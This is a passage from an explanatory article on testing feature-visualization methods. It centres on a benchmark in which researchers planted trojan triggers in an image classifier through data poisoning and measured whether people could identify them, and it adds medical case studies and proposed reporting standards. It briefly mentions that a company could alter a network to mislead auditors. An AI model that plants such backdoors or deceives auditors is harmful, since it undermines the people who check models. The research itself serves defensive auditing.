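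| Style | Repaint 1 in 3,000 photographs in a new texture and change the label | Elephant skin, "ice cream" | 82–100 |
| Natural feature | Change the label of about 1 in 1,500 photographs that already contain an object | Fork, "cicada" | 31–43 |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any photograph. The others worked only on photographs of one class. For example, a green star made the network classify wallets as orangutans but was not supposed to affect other classes. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

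Casper and colleagues compared nine methods. Four were versions of feature visualization, made with the Lucent library. They maximized either the class output or ten neurons in the layer before it, chosen because they raised that output most. The image was stored either in Fourier coordinates, as in the 2017 method, or as a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The other five methods came from research on attacking classifiers or defending them against attack:

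- TABOR, a tool for finding planted trojans, searches for a compact pattern that produces the target class when it covers part of a photograph.
- An adversarial patch is a square of optimized pixels that has the same effect when pasted at random places in many photographs.
- RFLA-Perturb makes such a patch with an image generator, by adjusting the generator's internal activations.
- RFLA-Gen retrains the generator itself, so that it can produce many different patches.
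- SNAFUE looks through real images for patches that the network represents much like the generated ones, and keeps those that fool it best.

For each trigger and method, the researchers made 100 images and kept the ten that best met the method's objective. They showed each method's images to a separate group of 100 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options. The wrong options resembled the right one in colour or meaning. Random guessing would be correct 12.5 percent of the time.

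The table shows the percentage of right answers. The averages for each kind of trigger are calculated from the 12 individual scores that Casper and colleagues published.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class output, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Class output, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
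| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Images from all nine methods | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

People who saw images made in Fourier coordinates did no better than chance. The settings may partly explain this poor result for the 2017 method, because they often need retuning for a new network. The researchers used the code without changes, and some of the searches on inner neurons failed and left plain grey images.

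Switching from Fourier coordinates to a CPPN raised the score for the class output from 12 to 37 percent, although both searches maximized the same output. Whether anyone finds the fault can therefore depend on how the image is stored.

Images of inner neurons were less helpful than images of the class output. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons together usually detect a trigger, and that images of single neurons also show many things unrelated to the trigger.

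The averages hide large differences between triggers. With the CPPN images of the class output, 97 percent of people found the smiley face but only 1 percent found the strawberry. With RFLA-Perturb, 98 percent found the fork, compared with 1 percent for the closely related RFLA-Gen. A score of 1 percent is far below chance, so the images led people to a wrong answer. Because the differences are so large and there were only 12 triggers, the ten-point gap between RFLA-Perturb and the CPPN images could easily reverse with another 12.

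Some of the successes are also doubtful. TABOR's images looked essentially like random noise, yet 45 percent of people who saw them chose the right answer for the jellybean style. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like jellybeans than like the other options. People would have learned nothing from it without a list of options to choose from.

CLIP was a poor substitute for people on the same questions. Its average confidence in the right answer ranged from 6 to 21 percent and was lowest for RFLA-Perturb, which had helped people most.

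The benchmark omits an obvious comparison with ordinary dataset examples. Dataset examples couldn't reveal a smiley face or an elephant-skin texture that no photograph contains, which is an advantage of optimization. But photographs do contain forks, and this network labelled about 31 percent of photographs with forks as cicadas. Someone who looked through the photographs labelled "cicada" might have noticed the forks quickly.

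Attribution methods did badly even when the photographs contained the trigger. The researchers tested 16 methods on photographs with the patches and measured how well each method's map matched the patch's location. Only one method, which covers parts of the image in turn and measures how the output changes, consistently did better than a simple edge detector.

### The 2024 competition

The researchers then invited others to beat the 49 percent that people had reached with all nine methods together. Each entry consisted of ten images or captions per trigger, and the organizers again tested these on 100 people. In a separate challenge, entrants had to identify four secret natural triggers by any means.

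MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks the four entries in the main contest. RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of RFLA-Gen, came first and set a record. FEUD came second. It optimizes a patch, has a CLIP-based program describe the patch in words, and gives both to a diffusion model, which redraws the patch. TextCAVs came third. It translates words into directions in the network's activations and lists the words to which a class output is most sensitive, so it produces no images. Prototype Generation, Tagade and Rumbelow's version of ordinary feature visualization, came last.

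*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) also gives the guesses for the secret triggers, with the class that each trigger produces in brackets.

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| TextCAVs | Right | Right | Right | Right |
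| FEUD | Right | Basket | Right | Right |
| Prototype Generation | Right | Right | Right | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Right | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, without a list of options. This is much more impressive than the multiple-choice scores, although the guessers were specialists using their own methods. Specialists using Prototype Generation found three of the four, so the images that helped lay people least could still help the people who made them.

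Some of the wrong guesses probably describe the class itself rather than the trigger, since barrels and baskets look like drums, and boxing gloves go with punching bags. Moore and Shriver's published captions for FEUD show the same problem. They correctly mention a clownfish, a green star and a fork. But the jaguar style makes the network answer "vizsla", a breed of dog, and its caption describes a dog in the grass, so a diffusion model given this caption may well draw a convincing dog.

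No entry solved the style triggers. Casper, Yun and colleagues conclude that either current methods can't interpret these triggers well or lay people can't recognize them.

No later benchmark seems to have the same design. Other work on trojans mostly does not involve a human observer. An earlier contest, *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), was about detecting and reconstructing trojans designed to be hard to detect. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses knowledge of the trigger to find the direction that represents the trigger inside the network, then removes the backdoor.

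### Would the same methods find a natural flaw?

Casper and colleagues describe their benchmark as one way to gain evidence about a method, and warn that real debugging may be much harder. Networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than other flaws. But strength can't be the only factor, because the natural triggers worked less than half the time and were still the easiest to find with RFLA-Perturb.

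The help participants received is a bigger concern. They knew which of the 1,000 classes had a fault, and in the main test they also had a list of possible answers. Someone inspecting a real classifier has neither kind of help, and may not even know that there is a fault. RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, which found all four secret triggers, also used a clean network. When a flaw arises in ordinary training, there is usually no clean copy to compare against.

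The triggers were also designed to be easy to recognize. The organizers said in *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* that they expected strongly regularized images to do well for this reason. The benchmark therefore favours methods that draw recognizable objects, but a real flaw may involve a texture or a faint artefact that has no name.

Natural flaws, unlike planted triggers, are often related to the class they produce. For example, the 2015 images of dumbbells included arms, which often appear in photographs of dumbbells. RFLA-Gen2 and FEUD both penalize patches that resemble the target class. This helps to separate a fork trigger from its target class, cicada, but it might also erase the arms from the dumbbell images.

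For these reasons, success on the benchmark is weak evidence that a method will find natural flaws. Failure is somewhat more informative, because a method that can't reveal a strong, nameable trigger in a known class will probably do poorly on anything subtler, unless it failed because of bad settings.

Casper and colleagues also looked for natural flaws by running SNAFUE on a ResNet-18 with no planted triggers. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the five classes it was most often confused with, they searched for real image patches that would make the network mistake one for the other. Pasting a cat onto an envelope made the network more likely to answer "carton", and pasting young children onto a tandem bicycle made it more likely to answer "tricycle". Of the 50,000 patches they found, 6.9 percent worked at least half the time. That is a respectable rate, since only 10.4 percent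 of patches cut from photographs of the target class itself worked that often.

The method mostly failed between unrelated classes. The researchers tried to turn ten kinds of clothing into ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and traffic lights, and only one patch in 1,000 worked at least half the time.

These are real faults, and the evidence for them is good because the researchers pasted in each patch, taken from a real image, and measured the result. They used optimized images only to guide the search. They did not repair the network. SNAFUE had found only one of the four secret triggers, so a method can do badly on planted faults and still find natural ones. Someone would have to rank several methods on both kinds of fault to learn how well the benchmark predicts practical success, and nobody seems to have done this.

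### Tissue and cancer classifiers

In medicine, experts know what each class should look like, but not what the network uses to recognize it. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pathologists could recognize optimized images of tissue.

Both classifiers consisted of UNI, a large vision transformer for pathology, and a final linear layer, which was the only part trained for these tasks. The first sorted squares of colorectal tissue, about 0.11 mm wide, into nine types such as fat, muscle and tumour. It was trained on 100,000 squares from 86 slides and was right 92 percent of the time. The second sorted tumour tissue into 11 cancer types and was right 86 percent of the time.

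For each class, the researchers started from random noise in Fourier coordinates and maximized the class score for 8,192 steps. Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, then labelled real squares and optimized images, and could say they were unsure.

The main measure was Fleiss' kappa, which shows how far the pathologists agreed with each other beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

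where $P_o$ is the share of pairs of labels that agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. For the nine tissue types, kappa was 0.75 on real squares and 0.31 on optimized images. If the pathologists used all nine labels equally often, two of them would agree on about 78 percent of the real squares and 39 percent of the optimized images.

Several images matched textbook descriptions. The image for fat had large empty spaces with thin walls between them, the one for lymphocytes (a kind of immune cell) was packed with small dark nuclei, and the one for tumour showed crowded, irregular glands. Pathologists identified these fairly consistently, but they often confused muscle with the connective tissue around a tumour. Both stain pink and contain long, thin cells.

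The cancer images were much less successful. Cancers that form glands looked alike whether they came from the colon, lung or prostate. Pathologists also made errors that are harder to excuse, such as labelling breast cancer as kidney cancer and lymphoma as sarcoma. They hardly agreed on the exact cancer type, yet the classifier could usually tell the types apart in real tissue. The images must therefore have left out much of what separates the types, or shown it in a form that pathologists don't recognize.

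The researchers also made activation atlases, which cover a whole layer instead of one class. They recorded a middle layer's activations for all the training squares, arranged similar ones near each other on a map and divided the map into cells. For each cell, they averaged the activations and optimized an image to reproduce that average. Kappa for the atlas images was 0.58 for the nine tissue types and 0.82 for a few broad cancer groups, but only 0.11 for the 11 exact types.

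Gustav and colleagues attribute the confusion to the tissue itself, because pathologists also disagree more about real squares when the cancers are similar. This explains part of the pattern, but it can't explain why agreement on the same nine tissue types fell from 0.75 to 0.31 when optimized images replaced real ones.

Even a perfect match with textbook descriptions would leave the main uncertainty, which is what the classifier relies on. If it relied partly on how one hospital stains its slides, its optimized image might still contain convincing glands. Gustav and colleagues describe the images as exploratory summaries, not causal explanations. They don't report that the images changed a diagnosis, a label or the classifier. The images influenced which layer the researchers used for the atlases, but otherwise only illustrated what the classifier had learned.

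### Counting bacterial colonies

MicrobiaNet, a small convolutional network, counts the bacterial colonies in a cluster but does poorly on clusters of three or more. Its developers blamed the training data, half of which showed single colonies. Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026) sought to diagnose the fault in *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*.

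The researchers followed the 2017 approach and made eight images for each of a few filters in every layer. Most showed simple textures, and one filter in the last convolutional layer seemed to respond to red blobs that vaguely resembled colonies. The researchers judged the images uninformative and left them out of the next experiment.

The researchers diagnosed the fault by other means. The network mostly confused neighbouring colony counts, such as four and five, instead of defaulting to one. When they plotted its outputs for the training images, those for clusters of three to six colonies overlapped almost completely. They also retrained the network with equal numbers of every class, and its F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, fell from 0.82 to 0.76. They concluded that the main problem was that clusters of different sizes look alike. Balancing the classes meant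 discarding about three quarters of the data, which probably explains some of the drop, but it clearly didn't fix the fault.

The only effect of feature visualization here was the researchers' decision to stop using it. The test conditions were not very favourable to the method, because the researchers visualized a handful of filters and none of the class outputs. An image of a filter can show that the filter detects blobs, but not how the network distinguishes four blobs from five. Images for the "four colonies" and "five colonies" outputs would have been more relevant to the fault.

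## Reporting a visualization, and what shared standards would allow

A published image doesn't show how many searches failed, whether the researcher chose the unit because its image looked good, or how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. Researchers can report all of this now, without first agreeing on what feature visualization is for.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a similar rule for research on networks' internals. A paper should state whether its claim is causal and what strategy supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of the assumptions elsewhere. Two other people found no such section in a sample of 30 papers,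 but they worked mainly from titles and abstracts, so the full papers may disclose more.

For an optimized image, a useful report has seven parts:

1. State exactly which claim the image is meant to support, and a result that would refute it.
2. Give the rule for choosing the unit, and say how many other units the same rule produced and how many of those gave readable images.
3. List the target, optimizer, number of steps, transformations and penalties. If a learned prior steered the search, name its training data.
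4. Give the number of runs and show every result, including the failures.
5. Compare the activation with the range for photographs.
6. Print dataset examples beside the image, from the middle of the range as well as the top.
7. List every check with its pass mark, and say which ones failed.

The last part draws on *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which matches common faults with remedies. For instance, the remedy for hand-picked examples is to test random samples and report negative results.

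Researchers should set the pass marks before they see the results. Otherwise, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out, they can quietly replace a claim that failed with a weaker one. That paper sets no pass mark for feature visualization, which it calls "not falsifiable". This is true of a picture by itself, but researchers can test and refute a claim based on it.

### A sample report

The unit, the network and all the numbers in this example are invented.

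| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Channel 88 in a middle layer of an image classifier responds specifically to spoked wheels in ordinary photographs |
| Choice of unit | One of 40 channels drawn at random from 512 before anyone made images. Two raters both saw a clear theme in the images for 26 of the 40 |
| Settings | Average activation over all positions; Fourier coordinates, decorrelated colours and the 2017 transformations; 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05; no learned prior |
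| Runs | Ten, each from different noise. Eight images show spokes around a hub, and two show only fans of thin lines |
| Activation, optimized images | Median 14.2, range 11.9 to 15.6 |
| Activation, 50,000 photographs | Median 0.1, 99th percentile 2.4, highest 6.1 |
| Top nine photographs | Seven bicycle wheels, a Ferris wheel and an open umbrella |
| Nine photographs near the 95th percentile | Two wheels, four umbrellas and three palm leaves |

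The researcher set the pass marks before running the checks.

| Check | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting noise | Spokes in at least 8 of 10 images | 8 | Passed |
| Random weights | Spokes in none of 10 images | 0 | Passed |
| 200 pairs of similar scenes, one with a wheel | Wheel scores higher in 80% | 89% | Passed |
| Covering the wheel | Activation falls by at least half | Falls by 61%, or 7% if the square covers something else | Passed |
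| 200 pairs of a wheel and another object with radiating lines | Wheel scores higher in 80% | 56% | Failed |
| People's predictions, 300 answers with the image and 300 without | At least 10 points better with the image | 72% against 66% | Failed |

The fifth check refutes the claim. Its margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the channel may distinguish wheels from umbrellas and palm leaves no better than chance. "Thin lines radiating from a centre" is probably a better description, but the researcher thought of it after seeing these results and has to test it on new photographs. People's predictions improved by six points, with a margin of error of about seven, so the image may not have helped them. Nobody switched the channel off, so the report includes no claim about its effect on the classifier's decisions.

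Someone who saw only one of the eight clear images would probably have called this a wheel detector. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a translation model. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to doctors looks the same as one that responds to men. Only examples of female doctors, or of men who aren't doctors, can show which it is. Here, the umbrellas show that the detector responds to more than wheels.

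A fixed format also makes results easier to search. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, stored statistics about each unit of a small image classifier in records with set fields. On average, 97 percent of the top five search results were relevant, compared with 20 percent for a more conventional search of the same statistics. In a language model, however, adding some fields to the records made the search worse.

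### What happened with attribution methods

Attribution researchers faced the same problem earlier. Their maps often looked convincing, but nobody knew what a correct map should look like. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for whether a map depends on the network at all:

- Replace the network's weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. The map should change.
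- Shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it has memorized them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradient maps and GradCAM passed. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed. Its map of a bird hardly changed when every weight was random, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

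For some other methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The Integrated Gradients map still showed the bird's outline after they randomized several blocks of layers, and its correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the values. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

The tests are easy to run, and other researchers adopted them. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) report the random-weights test for new methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to networks that locate objects.

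But the tests did not settle which methods are good. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the results depend on the task. If a photograph contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, and a good method would fail the test. They therefore joined photographs from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group, here the espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso with this network but both objects with a random one, so the method, which had failed in 2018, now passed.

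Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is mostly example maps, but a few clear examples are enough to show that the task matters. They agree that a method is useless for debugging if it ignores the network. But they worry that almost any method may pass a fair version of the test, which would then be too weak to rank methods.

Attribution researchers still disagree about stricter measures. Suppose a network labels a review positive if it contains "great" or "superb", a particular review contains both, and an explanation highlights only "great". A measure called sufficiency keeps the highlighted word and deletes the rest. The label stays the same, so the explanation gets the best possible score. Comprehensiveness deletes the highlighted word instead. The label again stays the same, because "superb" is still there, but on this measure an unchanged label gives a bad score. *Navigating Disagreement Among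 Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Researchers could adopt the random-weights test for feature visualization immediately. It would expose images whose content comes mainly from the prior, but experience with attribution suggests it would not show which of the methods that pass is best.

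### Current proposals for common criteria

Researchers can choose from many automatic measures of explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use such measures, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They classify each group by the type of explanation it suits, the context it needs and which of seven qualities it measures. The qualities include fidelity to the model, plausibility to people and consistency.

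They also explain why looking at a few examples is poor evidence. An explanation may look sensible because the model and the explanation method both work, or because both are faulty. It may look strange because the method has correctly revealed a faulty model, or because the method is faulty and the model is fine. A viewer can't tell which from the picture alone.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose judging research on networks' internals in five ways: whether it credits the right components, how much of the behaviour it explains, whether the result is stable, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. They define three measures for the last of these. Explanation utility is

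$$U = P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

Debugging utility has the same form, with a repaired error in place of a correct prediction. The third measure is agreement between raters beyond chance, such as Cohen's kappa.

Explanation utility suits feature visualization well because it subtracts what people could guess without help. In the covered-photograph task, people were 67 percent accurate with optimized images and 60 percent accurate without references, so the utility is 7 percentage points.

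The agreement measure needs more care. Suppose that, in the invented example, the two raters both saw a theme for 26 of the 40 channels, neither did for 7, and they disagreed about the other 7. They agreed 82.5 percent of the time. One saw a theme for 30 channels and the other for 29, so they would have agreed 61.25 percent of the time by chance, and kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.825-0.6125}{1-0.6125} \approx 0.55.$$

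This is moderate agreement, but both raters might also have agreed that channel 88 detects wheels. Agreement shows only that people interpret an image the same way, and their interpretation could still be wrong.

Practitioners would be most persuaded by evidence that the method helps them debug networks. Casper and colleagues' benchmark came close to providing this, but it tested whether people could name a planted fault, not whether they could repair it. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes a repair test for agents that learn from rewards, on the principle that understanding a mechanism means being able to fix it when it breaks.

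Barez and colleagues also measure sensitivity to settings by subtracting the lowest result from the highest and dividing by the average. For the three activations in Lucid's tutorial (2,420, 1,853 and 1,196), the sensitivity to the choice of transformations is 0.67. This number doesn't show whether the three pictures would lead a viewer to different conclusions.

Their framework includes specific advice for sparse autoencoders and three other families of methods, but not for feature visualization. They describe it as a starting point and acknowledge that its thresholds may be arbitrary and that running every test may require too many resources for large studies.

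### What agreed tests would make possible

There is a strong case for using common tests to compare visualization methods. Researchers test their methods on different units, with different photographs and different questions, so a score of 95 percent in one paper may be no better than 80 percent in another. A fixed set of units and query photographs, with a control group that sees no images, would solve most of this problem. The planted-trigger benchmark, which tested nine methods on the same 12 faults, already showed that a common test is possible.

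Comparing networks is harder. Settings differ, and a prior may also suit one network better than another, as Nguyen and colleagues warned in their 2019 survey. A standard could give every network the same tuning budget and require results with at least two priors. If the ranking changed with the prior, it would be unreliable. But even with equal tuning, a difference might come from the search rather than the networks. Photographs require no search, so they are a better basis for this comparison.

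Some researchers want to train networks to be more interpretable. This would require a score that a computer can calculate thousands of times, so human tests could only serve as an occasional check. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's automatic score is fast enough, but a network could raise it by making each unit respond to photographs of one colour. The case for training on any current score is weak, although regular tests with people on new tasks would make such training safer.

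Lee and colleagues repeat a criticism from 2020 that component visualizations often build intuition without producing a testable hypothesis. Researchers can address this by making refutable claims, as the sample report does. Doing so takes little effort, doesn't require anyone else's agreement, and has the strongest case of the changes discussed here. Agreed pass marks would help mainly by stopping researchers from setting themselves easy ones.

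Outside audits would benefit from standards too, but they need the most from them. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that each was partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. An auditor can't wait for a third study to resolve such a conflict. A company could also follow every reporting rule for a network it had altered to produce misleading images, so auditors would have to run the checks themselves, with access to the network's weights and using photographs they chose. Even then, they should treat the images only as leads.

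### The case against settling on tests too early

Researchers would soon optimize for a single official score. They could improve FID by starting every search from a photograph, or raise activation by removing the constraints and publishing images that look like static. Either change would improve the score, but people might understand the units no better.

Different uses also need different tests. Someone looking for a hidden fault wants an image that reveals a rare cue, even if that cue hardly affects everyday predictions. Someone describing a unit's normal behaviour wants an image of the cues that usually affect it, and may find the first image misleading. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that American lenders must send to explain why they refused credit. They find that this legal setting justifies some choices about how to test an explanation but leaves others open. If a law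 with a stated purpose can't fully determine the test, a general standard for every use of feature visualization is unlikely to.

To answer the objection that standards restrict research, Lan and colleagues propose short guidelines that anyone can challenge and revise. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and say nobody should rely on an auditing system until people have tried and refined it. Their proposed platform for debating the guidelines has no active users yet.

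These objections apply much more to a required score than to a required report. One of Lan and colleagues' precedents is MIAME, a 2001 standard for experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once. It lists the minimum information that biologists should publish so that others can interpret and repeat an experiment, but it doesn't set a required score. A similar rule for feature visualization would have exposed the hand-picked units and missing controls in many earlier studies, and researchers could still argue about which test is best.
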